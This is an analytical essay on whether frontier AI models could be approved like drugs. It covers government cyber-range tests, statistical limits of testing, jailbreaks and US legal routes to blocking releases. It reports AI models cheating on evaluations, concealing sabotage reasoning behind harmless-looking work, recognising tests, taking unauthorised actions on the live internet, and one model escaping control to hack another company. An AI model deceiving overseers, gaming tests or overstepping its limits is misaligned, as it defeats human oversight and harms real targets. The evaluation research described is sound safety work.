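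For that, AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of computers. Its range called The Last Ones has 32 steps, from looking around a company's network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos completed the attack in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before, and got through 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so AISI learned little about its skill with industrial ones.

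Neither range had active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos could at least attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access, but that nobody could be sure how it would perform against good defences.

The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. It imitates a company that does sensitive research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no planted route for the attacker to find. The testers gave the model only the goal of recovering a scrambled administrator password that would give it control of the research computers. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would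 succeed.

It published the results on 1 December. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. A typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra about 15 hours and cost $168.

These tests can now show that a model can take over a fairly well-protected network with no human help, which the spring tests could not. But the conditions still favoured the attacker. A setup error let the models reach internal services they should have had to break into first. The network had automated protection but no security staff watching it, and the testers had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the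 result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but thought it "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

An outside evaluation in September had been more reassuring. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could do real damage but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Both findings can be right, because the targets differed and AISI's setup error helped the model. Still, a regulator that had cleared GPT-6 Astra in September because the model could not beat strong defences would have had to reopen the case in December.

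These tests measure what a model can do when someone orders it to attack, whereas a phase 3 drug trial measures both the benefits and the harms to people who take the drug. Cyber testers normally run models without the safeguards in the public version, as Anthropic notes, so they are not testing the product that customers get. In this respect a cyber evaluation is more like an animal toxicity test, which shows what harm a substance can do at a high dose. The 12 successes in 12 runs don't give the probability that anybody will be hurt. To estimate that, a regulator would need to know how many attackers would get access, how often the safeguards would stop them and how well their targets were defended. It would also need to count the attacks that defenders prevented by using the model's same skill to find and repair flaws.

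### How much ten runs can prove

If a model succeeds in three of ten runs, its estimated success rate is 30 percent, but luck strongly affects a result from so few runs. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate at least 95 times in 100.

The lower end, about 7 percent, is the success rate at which a model would have a 2.5 percent chance of succeeding three or more times in ten. The upper end, about 65 percent, is the rate at which it would have the same chance of succeeding three or fewer times. So the spring result fits a model that completes the attack about once in 15 attempts, but also one that completes it about two times in three. The table applies the same method to the other results.

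| Range | Model | Successful runs | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

Larger test collections have the same problem at the highest difficulty levels, where they contain few tasks. METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI can complete, estimated that an early version of Mythos would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person at least 16 hours. The 95 percent interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*.

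How much this matters depends on what the regulator wants to know. A single success is enough to show that a model can complete the attack, and 12 successes in 12 attempts show that it does so reliably on that network. A rule that depended on an exact success rate would be much harder to apply. For example, if the law allowed models that failed the attack more than half the time, three successes in ten attempts would not be enough to tell whether Mythos complied.

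Proving safety takes many more trials than proving danger. Suppose a model has probability p of giving a harmful answer in each of n independent trials. The chance that testers see no harmful answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate reasonably consistent with seeing none, they set this chance to 5 percent and solve for p. When p is small, the answer is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

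After 3,000 trials without a failure, then, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If a harm never appeared among the 1,130 people in the Journavx safety data, the same rule would support only a rate below about 1 in 380. AI testers have an advantage because they can run thousands of trials overnight. But a popular model handles far more requests than a drug has patients. At a million requests a day, a failure rate just under 1 in 1,000 would mean almost 1,000 failures daily.

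### When attackers choose the inputs

The rule of three assumes that trials resemble later use, as if both were drawn at random from the same pool. Drug trials roughly meet this condition because nobody deliberately picks out the patients a drug would hurt most. Misuse tests do not meet it, since an attacker will keep looking for a request that gets past a model's safeguards.

If one prompt in ten million makes a model drop its safeguards, testers who try 3,000 random prompts have about a 0.03 percent chance of hitting one, so they will almost certainly find none. They can correctly conclude that fewer than 1 in 1,000 random prompts succeed, but that result is useless against an attacker who finds a bad prompt, because the attacker can reuse it every time and post it online. More random trials won't solve the problem unless they cover nearly everything an attacker might try.

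Attackers can also automate the search for jailbreaks, inputs that defeat a model's safeguards. In February 2026, AISI described a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests, and reported that it succeeded against the best-defended systems.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but it was measured on a fixed set of attacks. If each new attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker would have an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, so an attacker may not get 20 tries. OpenAI also checks new models against jailbreaks that earlier testing uncovered. This keeps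 known jailbreaks from working again, but it cannot show how many remain undiscovered.

### Models that recognise a test

The Journavx researchers kept patients and doctors from knowing who had the real drug, but the drug itself could not act differently because it was being tested. That possibility has become a practical problem with AI models. Carpenter and Ezell warned in 2024 that training might teach advanced models to behave well during tests and differently afterwards. AISI now lists this among the important limits of its own work, because a model that detects an evaluation may change its behaviour and make the results unreliable.

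Models can learn a lot from their surroundings. When AISI placed an AI agent in a sealed test environment on its research platform, the agent still worked out the institute's name and identified one of its staff. AISI has also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

One remedy is to make tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes simulated work that none of the tested models could reliably tell from real use, but still lists models' ability to recognize tests as a limitation. In related tests of three Anthropic models, AISI found no case of a model sabotaging research against its users' wishes. The institute cautioned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, which its method might miss.

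In a later study, researchers gave models a work history that already contained reasoning about sabotage. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its private reasoning disagreed with its visible work, which it presented as harmless, in 65 percent of cases, compared with 5 to 8 percent for two earlier Claude models. AISI does not know the cause. The scenario was artificial, but a reviewer who read only the finished work would have missed most of what Mythos was doing.

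Mistaking a real system for a simulation has also caused trouble. Anthropic describes four incidents in which evaluators told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, when a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. In July 2026 AISI ran seven models through 122 attempts at two cyber ranges and found 19 cases of agents taking unauthorised action on the live internet, some of it against real people and organisations. According to the institute's technical paper, which Simon Willison quotes, it is uncertain how far the model in the incident understood that its targets were real. Testers cannot easily predict how a model will act in another situation if they can't tell what it believed about this one.

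A model cannot fake breaking into a network, so the Astra successes count even if the models recognised that they were being tested. A failure is weaker evidence, because a model that recognises a test might hold back. Test recognition weakens tests of behaviour most, because a model could behave well only when it recognises a test.

### Models that change after approval

A pill sold five years after approval should contain the same active molecule as the pills in the trial, but developers keep improving their AI models, sometimes under the same name. AISI's first results for Mythos Preview came from an early version. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version, which the institute received later, completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three. The newer version also solved Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had solved, in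 three of ten attempts.

The first comparison is weak evidence of improvement. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, luck would produce a gain of three or more about one time in five. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely, and Epoch AI, a research organisation, also describes the April version as much stronger than the early one. Epoch adds that some people who thought Mythos was no better than GPT-5.5 had been looking at tests of the early version. They were right about that version, but Anthropic had given its partners the stronger one.

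Regulators would therefore have to approve an exact version and specify which changes require a new test. Testing every small correction would make developers wait for permission to fix faults, including safety faults, while testing only models with a new name would let a developer double a model's hacking ability without telling anyone. Regulators would also have to limit the scaffold and token budget, because a customer can change both without altering the weights.

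Retesting can be quick, at least for cyber skills. At the median price, 12 runs of Zero Energy with GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000 in computing, and each run takes less than a day. Building a good test costs more, but a regulator could afford to repeat the runs for every substantial update, which would be impractical with a phase 3 trial.

### A test for one danger

Most of these difficulties come from trying to prove that a model is safe in general. Hassett spoke more narrowly, of models that could create vulnerabilities. A regulator that tested only for hacking could state the danger precisely, fix a generous token budget as the dose, and choose a full takeover of a defended network as the outcome. It would not need to estimate the probability of every possible harm. The June order took this narrower approach and set its threshold with a classified benchmark.

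Companies already set thresholds of this kind for themselves. OpenAI classes a model's cyber ability as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Testers can turn much of that definition into tasks with clear results. In 2024 AISI published a template for a structured argument that a model lacks offensive cyber ability. A developer using it would describe the tests it ran, explain why a dangerous model would have passed them, and give reasons to think the tested model was trying to succeed.

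This would probably work well for the many models that are far below the threshold. If a model fails at easy attacks even with a large budget and a good scaffold, a regulator can approve it quickly without knowing anything about its other uses. The approval would mean only that the model lacks one dangerous skill. It might still give bad medical advice or help with fraud.

For the strongest models, the same test gives a clear answer but doesn't settle what to do. GPT-6.2 Astra has the skill, so the case for releasing it depends on its safeguards. A clean record proves much less about safeguards, because attackers choose the inputs. A regulator could still require strong safeguards, give only defenders early access or delay release, but it would be judging how much risk is acceptable, as the FDA does with a toxic cancer drug.

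The tests also become less useful as models improve. Among the shorter tasks that AISI uses to track progress, Mythos completed the six longest on every attempt, even under a deliberately low token limit. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of task models could handle was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and both Mythos and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. Zero Energy took five months to build, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it at the first attempt. A regulator relying on such tests would need the staff to build a harder one before each new generation of models.

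## Who could lawfully refuse a release

The FDA can refuse a drug because Congress made it illegal to sell a new drug without approval and gave the agency the job of deciding. Congress also let companies challenge the decision in court. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning sued after the FDA withdrew approval of one of its drugs without a hearing, and the Fourth Circuit ruled for the company. The case also helped to define "substantial evidence".

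No federal law sets up an approval system for AI models like the FDA's for drugs. No general licensing rule requires developers to get permission before releasing a model, so an office that tested one and disliked the results would have no approval to withhold.

### What an executive order could add

A president can tell CAISI to test models, write a testing procedure and invite companies to take part, but an order forcing them to take part or to hold back a model would have to rest on an existing statute. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills by executive order, even to keep up production during the Korean War, because no law gave him that power.

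Two days after Hassett's interview, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026) discussed why the executive branch lacks clear authority to require vetting, in *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response*, a podcast from the legal site Lawfare. Dean Ball had been a senior AI adviser in Trump's White House, so this view was not limited to the president's opponents. Ball and Kevin Frazier had proposed a voluntary alternative in which CAISI would "kick the tires" of a new model before release. The three also discussed whether FDA-style licensing would eventually come anyway.

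In *AI #167*, his newsletter of 7 May, Mowshowitz also wrote that a veto was probably illegal, but he doubted that this would stop the White House. He wrote in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* that Anthropic had gone along with the White House's objection to wider access to Mythos, although it was unclear whether officials had any legal authority to block it. When a company complies with an informal request, no court rules on whether the government could have forced it to, whereas an FDA refusal is a written decision that the drug's maker can challenge.

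### Purchasing conditions

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that officials might not need a new statute. Because the government can choose what it buys, they could get much of the same result by making cooperation on testing a condition of federal contracts, especially for classified defence work.

Making testing a condition of federal business would give companies a reason to submit their models, but it could not make a release illegal. A developer willing to lose that business could still sell to everyone else. Samuel Roland made this objection to Tillipman and pointed to Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" in February, after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Even so, Anthropic's annualized revenue was $44 billion by May, according to Mowshowitz. Tillipman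 replied that the other companies had accepted the government's terms.

Both have a point. The threat works best on companies that want defence contracts, and is weakest in the most important case, when a developer has decided that a release is worth more than the contracts. A company can also sue over how officials use the power, and in June Anthropic was still fighting its blacklisting in court.

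### Export controls

Export law came closest to giving the government a veto over a release. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. It can impose the requirement on a single company immediately through an "is informed" letter, without first seeking public comment. Officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

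On 12 June 2026 Commerce notified Anthropic of export controls on its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company needed a licence to give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to them. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that they stayed offline for 18 days, until Commerce withdrew the controls.

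The letter therefore stopped public access in practice, but its legal basis is much less certain. Export controls apply to foreigners, so a developer that could verify its customers might still sell to American citizens and permanent residents. The government would also have to show that using a model over the internet is an export. A customer abroad sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer, but never receives the weights.

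Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that the Commerce Department's own rules mostly weigh against treating such access as an export. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. In 2016 it explained that potential access alone to a technology does not count as receiving it. Its rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the programmer's original instructions from it.

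That last exclusion undercuts what is probably the government's best argument, that access to a model may reveal some of the underlying technology. A rival can ask the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. But reverse-engineering object code can also reveal underlying technology, and the rule still excludes object code.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who took part in the Lawfare conversation, considers the legal basis plausible, at least on its face. He suggests that some of the models' individual answers could count as controlled technology if they contained information needed for a cyberattack. This would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's safeguards failed to block such answers, and the company and the government disagreed about whether they did. (Rozenshtein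 has since joined Anthropic's staff.) The Harvard essay objects that the letter named the models themselves and did not mention individual answers. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries but restricted foreigners from every country.

A bill the House passed in January gives some support to the narrower reading. It would extend export controls to remote use of American technology, which would hardly be necessary if existing law clearly covered it. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the letter on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

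Even if a court had upheld the letter, the procedure would have had little in common with drug approval. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. Commerce had published no standard that a developer could have met in advance.

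### Emergency production and sanctions law

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, lets a president direct private industry for national defence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, examined it in February, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was threatening to use it to get Claude on the Pentagon's terms. The government most often uses the Act to put its orders ahead of other customers' orders. This speeds up delivery to the government but does not stop anyone else from buying the product.

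Its power to allocate "materials, services, and facilities" is broader. The government used it during the Korean War to ration copper and aluminium between military and civilian production. A president might try to ration a dangerous model too, for example by reserving it for companies that defend critical networks. On paper, this could keep the model from the public. But presidents have barely used the allocation power since the 1950s, and rationing a scarce metal differs from banning a product because it is dangerous.

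A developer would probably invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts doubt that Congress meant to hand over vast powers in vague language. The Supreme Court had recently relied on it to strike down most of Trump's emergency tariffs. Congress had extended the Act only through September 2026, so any later use would also depend on a further renewal.

The Act gives firmer support for demanding information. Biden used it to make developers report their training runs and test results, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the president still has that power. Such reports would help a regulator learn about a model before release, but the developer could file its report and release the model the same day.

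Sanctions law is another possible basis for refusing a release. The government already uses it to restrict the sale of some cloud services to Russia. But like export law, it requires a foreign connection, and Congress has barred presidents from using it to block "informational materials". According to the Harvard essay, it is an even shakier basis for the June order than export law.

A ban on release would also face a free-speech challenge. Courts are especially suspicious of a "prior restraint", a government ban on speech before publication. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that restricting public access to a model or the release of its weights would be a prior restraint. But it also says the First Amendment probably does not protect the weights themselves, so the outcome is hard to predict.

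An uncertain power can still be useful to the government. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein quotes, observed that officials can sometimes get a result through consultation just because a power is available. A developer that has watched a rival lose its main products for 18 days has good reason to agree when officials next ask for a delay. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that this pressure amounts to licensing without a statute. The pressure does explain why companies comply, but a licence would also give them a published standard and a decision they could appeal.

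### Public regulators and secret testing

Görgen wrote on 22 May, after the White House postponed the first version of its order, that Hassett's comparison also hides a change of regulator. The leaked draft assigned classified testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence. Civilian bodies, including the agency that houses CAISI, would have helped decide which models to test.

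James Görgen considers the role of intelligence agencies the biggest difference from the FDA. The FDA is a civilian agency that takes public comments on its rules, publishes its evaluations and can be sued over its decisions. Intelligence agencies work in secret by default and answer mainly to congressional committees. Their duty is to protect the United States, so they have no particular reason to protect users in Lagos or São Paulo. Görgen argues that if the NSA studies a model and the company then sells it, the agency knows what the model can do but the public does not, and he does not count that as a safety review.

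He is a little generous to the FDA, which began publishing its refusal letters only in 2025. But patients can read a drug's label, and drugmakers know the legal standard in advance. With a secret threshold, the public would have nothing like a label to read, and AI developers wouldn't know the standard they had to meet. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) supported the draft order but conceded that a classified NSA benchmark would help officials favor some companies over others.

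The case for secrecy is that publishing a cyber test would help attackers and let developers train their models to do badly on it. The government may also have to keep its reasons for worrying secret. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, said in an article carried by Encode that companies don't always know what the government knows about its adversaries or its own systems. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to advanced models.

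But Himes was defending early access, which is different from a secret power to refuse a release. In the same article, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner suggested that officials could advise developers before a release without having a veto. She wished CISA, the civilian agency that helps defend American networks, had received early access to Mythos so that it could coordinate repairs.

Görgen's objection is much harder to answer if the government can block a sale. Even then, the government would have to classify only the test and some of the evidence. A law could still require it to publish the general standard, the deadline and the final decision, and let a judge examine the secret evidence in private, as federal judges already do in some national security cases.

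### What Congress would have to pass

To copy drug approval, Congress would have to ban developers from releasing a defined class of models without permission. It would have to choose an agency and require developers to run tests and meet a stated standard of proof. It would also need to set a deadline and let developers appeal.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, the largest developers would have to hire a private auditor with a federal licence, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The auditor would assess whether the developer's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is close to the question FDA reviewers ask about a drug. But the government would license the auditors, not the models, and a developer could release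 a model without waiting for approval.

The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of contributing to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in certain kinds of incident, such as a cyberattack. A first order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding of danger. If the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order, whereas drug law requires the maker to justify the drug. The developer could then go to federal court. No federal official could restrict a model over such a risk in any other way, so the bill would probably rule out another letter like the one in June if the reason for it was catastrophic risk.

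Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and possibly a floor vote in December.

Several other proposals would also let officials stop a dangerous model without requiring approval for every release:

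- **The AI Kill Switch Act.** The homeland security secretary could order a developer to slow or shut down a system capable of catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July.
- **Anthropic's draft bill.** Commerce could block a model only by persuading a federal judge first, and no other agency could suspend one. The company has shared the draft privately with members of Congress, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).
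- **The Senate draft.** The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in court. Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating it with Democrat Amy Klobuchar in September, but they had published no text and the negotiators disagreed over who should run the tests, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

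The Senate draft could create a power close to the FDA's, depending on whether developers would have to wait for a decision before releasing a model. Bernie Sanders's September bill would plainly require approval before deployment, but it was still in committee when *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, in Tom's Guide, described it.

Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, with 56 seats in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Most bills need 60 votes there, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Cruz has said he hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*). Trump could still veto a bill, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set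 their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes him as hostile to anything that might hold the industry back.

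## The case for drug-style approval

On the day of Hassett's interview, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, responded with a post welcoming the White House's admission that AI is dangerous and that the government must regulate it. He did not discuss how the FDA approves drugs. Hassett had talked about damage to American businesses and government agencies, but Sanders also feared for jobs, civil rights and the survival of humanity. He had already called for an approval system that would cover all these risks.

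### Sanders's own proposals

Six weeks before the interview, Sanders had introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the Senate. It would stop companies from building or upgrading large data centres until Congress had passed laws requiring the government to "review and approve" AI products before release. The review would have to ensure that products are "safe and effective", the two standards of American drug law. The products would also have to pose no threat to working families' health, to privacy and civil rights, or to "the future of humanity".

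The bill does not define an AI product or explain what would make one effective. Read literally, it calls for federal approval of a photo-editing app as well as of Claude Mythos. It also would not set up the review itself. The moratorium was meant to pressure Congress, which would have to meet a long list of demands before construction could resume. These included union jobs at data centres and no increase in customers' electricity bills, so even a senator who wanted drug-style approval for dangerous models might have voted against the bill.

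By August, Sanders wanted the companies to pause AI development without waiting for a law, and he asked them to do so in a letter to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta (Sanders, 2026). He cited July news that OpenAI had lost control of a model, which hacked into another company's computers, and similar reports from Anthropic and Meta. He also cited the first use of AI to create new viruses.

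Sanders then wrote that the moment for the companies to act on their own promises "is here". In 2023 Anthropic had committed to pause if it could no longer follow its safety procedures as its models grew. In 2025 Meta said it would stop developing a model if it could not reduce a critical risk, and OpenAI said it would halt at a "critical" level of capability until strong safeguards were in place.

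All three promises depended on the company's safeguards as well as on what its models could do, so a company could agree that a model was dangerous and still deny that it had to pause. Sanders offered the escapes as evidence that the safeguards had failed, but he did not examine what each company had changed since. Still, the letter points to a real weakness, because each company decides when its own promise applies. With Journavx, the FDA rather than Vertex decided whether the evidence was good enough.

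On 3 September Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence, which usually means AI that surpasses people at almost all intellectual work. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. His co-sponsor Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, complained that cutting-edge AI was "less regulated than the average food truck" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

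They introduced the bill on 23 September. It would pause the development of other advanced AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would then have to submit a plan before developing an advanced model and get final approval before releasing it to the public. Drug companies similarly need the FDA's clearance to begin human trials and its approval to sell a drug. The department could also order a company to modify a dangerous system or disconnect it from the internet, according to Tom's Guide.

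The permanent ban has no real counterpart in drug approval. If the FDA refuses a drug, its maker can return with better evidence, but under the ban no evidence would win approval for a superintelligent system. Sanders told the Associated Press that such a system could act independently of human control (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). If he is right, a regulator that approved one by mistake might be unable to withdraw it.

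The ban's scope depends on whether it includes AI that only matches human performance. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes only AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI about as capable as a person across most intellectual work. Such a model could fall under the summary's definition but probably not the press release's.

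The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to deceive people, to modify the system's own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Deception is a broad enough category that a strict regulator might already find it in Mythos Preview, a model from April. In British sabotage tests, the model often presented its work as harmless when its private reasoning showed otherwise. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

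Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people "shouldn't be playing such games". But the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that also worries about superintelligence, did not endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, credited the sponsors with taking the danger seriously and said the problem needed "a more measured approach".

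Casar's remark about voluntary commitments is closer to Hassett's comparison. He said that letting companies set limits according to their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". That is too broad, since many products go on sale without a regulator's permission, but it is true of new drugs. People can also accept his argument for an outside judge without wanting a ban.

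### The op-ed in The Blaze

Hassett's idea also found support on the right. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, ran an op-ed, first published by RealClearPolitics, that called it "a good idea that deserves serious consideration". Its author, David Rivkin (not the lawyer of the same name), is a computational scientist who once directed AI governance at the insurer UnitedHealth Group.

In The Blaze's *It’s past time for the government to rein in AI* (2026), Rivkin begins with how AI can help attackers break into computer systems, write convincing phishing messages and make deepfakes, which are faked recordings or images of real people. Attackers can also target AI tools themselves, such as a company's chatbot. Rivkin quotes the head of the security firm CrowdStrike, who said that people without great skill were using AI to advance their attacks quickly and on a large scale. Rivkin also cites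 DeepLoad, malicious software that can use AI to disguise itself from traditional defences.

Rivkin then argues that people cannot keep up with threats that change daily. In Rivkin's view, Congress is too slow to write detailed technical rules, so it should empower a regulatory agency "to monitor and enforce AI safety standards". Rivkin cites the FDA as a "somewhat similar example" of an agency that protects the public by reviewing research and carrying out inspections.

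The op-ed's most detailed proposal is for Congress to order the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, to run a central, machine-readable database of AI cyber threats. Software vendors "can (and should)" submit new threats and ways to counter them. NIST already runs a national database of software vulnerabilities, so this would extend its existing work. Rivkin also thinks NIST, which has no regulatory powers, needs more authority to enforce its recommendations.

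None of this amounts to pre-release approval. Rivkin praises Hassett's plan at the start of the op-ed but never says that developers should need permission to release a model, what tests a model should pass or what should happen if it fails. An agency could monitor and enforce standards entirely after release. Rivkin's description of the FDA is also broad enough to include food, drugs and medical devices, and the agency does not approve everything it oversees. Companies can sell nutritional supplements without its approval, for example, as long as they do not claim that the supplements treat a disease.

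The database is closer to post-market surveillance, with NIST collecting reports of attacks much as the FDA collects reports of side effects. This approach suits most of the threats in the op-ed because criminals were already using available tools to send phishing messages and make deepfakes. A rule about new frontier models would not take those tools away.

It would do less to address the danger that prompted Hassett's remark. Mythos found flaws that nobody had reported, so no database would have contained them. Rivkin mentions Anthropic's announcement as evidence of the growing threat but does not discuss the company's decision to withhold the model so that defenders could patch first.

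The Blaze later published a different view from the op-ed's in Stephen Pimentel's *Is China so scary that we must hand over AI* (2026), an essay about the order that Trump signed in June. Pimentel, a San Francisco engineer, accepts that the cyber threat is real but objects that the government would classify its tests and its threshold, and would work closely with a few large developers. He calls the result "regulation's more exclusive cousin", with less accountability. He also regrets the shift from NIST, which works openly, to the NSA and the Treasury. He and Rivkin are fairly close on this point, since both would prefer a civilian standards agency at the centre.

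Zach Laidlaw, also writing for The Blaze, placed himself "somewhere in the middle". He wanted the government to stop AI companies from harming people outright, but he feared that a later left-wing administration would block models for "misinformation" when they contradicted its politics. Supporters of approval in any party should take this seriously, because whoever wins the next election inherits the power to block models. The FDA has less room for such abuse because its standard is public and its decisions can be appealed. Laidlaw's fear is therefore a good argument against an approval power with a vague or secret standard, but a weaker one against a power to block models only on specific grounds, such as proven hacking ability.

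### Proposals from 2023 and 2024

The comparison predates Hassett. At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked Sam Altman, the IBM executive Christina Montgomery and Gary Marcus to assume that somebody in the AI world might use the technology to kill everyone, and to name two or three reforms. Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a frequent critic of the AI industry, first proposed "a safety-review like we use with the FDA prior to widespread deployment", according to *Some quotes from Tuesday’s Senate hearing on AI*. He then proposed a nimble monitoring agency that could recall products.

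PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) reported that Altman wanted an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could revoke the licence of a company that broke its safety standards. Crowell & Moring's *Overview of the First U.S. Senate Hearing on the Oversight of A.I* adds that he also called for independent audits. Senator Dick Durbin was struck that large companies were asking for regulation, and summed up their message as "stop me before I innovate again".

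Montgomery preferred to regulate the uses of AI, at the point where "technology meets society", according to the U.S. Senate record of the hearing. Under this approach, an employer's hiring software would face rules, but the general model it runs on might not. Marcus thought existing agencies could each handle part of the problem but doubted that this would be enough. He thought there were too many risks, the field moved too fast and somebody had to coordinate the work. He therefore suggested a new cabinet-level organisation, and Sanders and Casar proposed one three years later.

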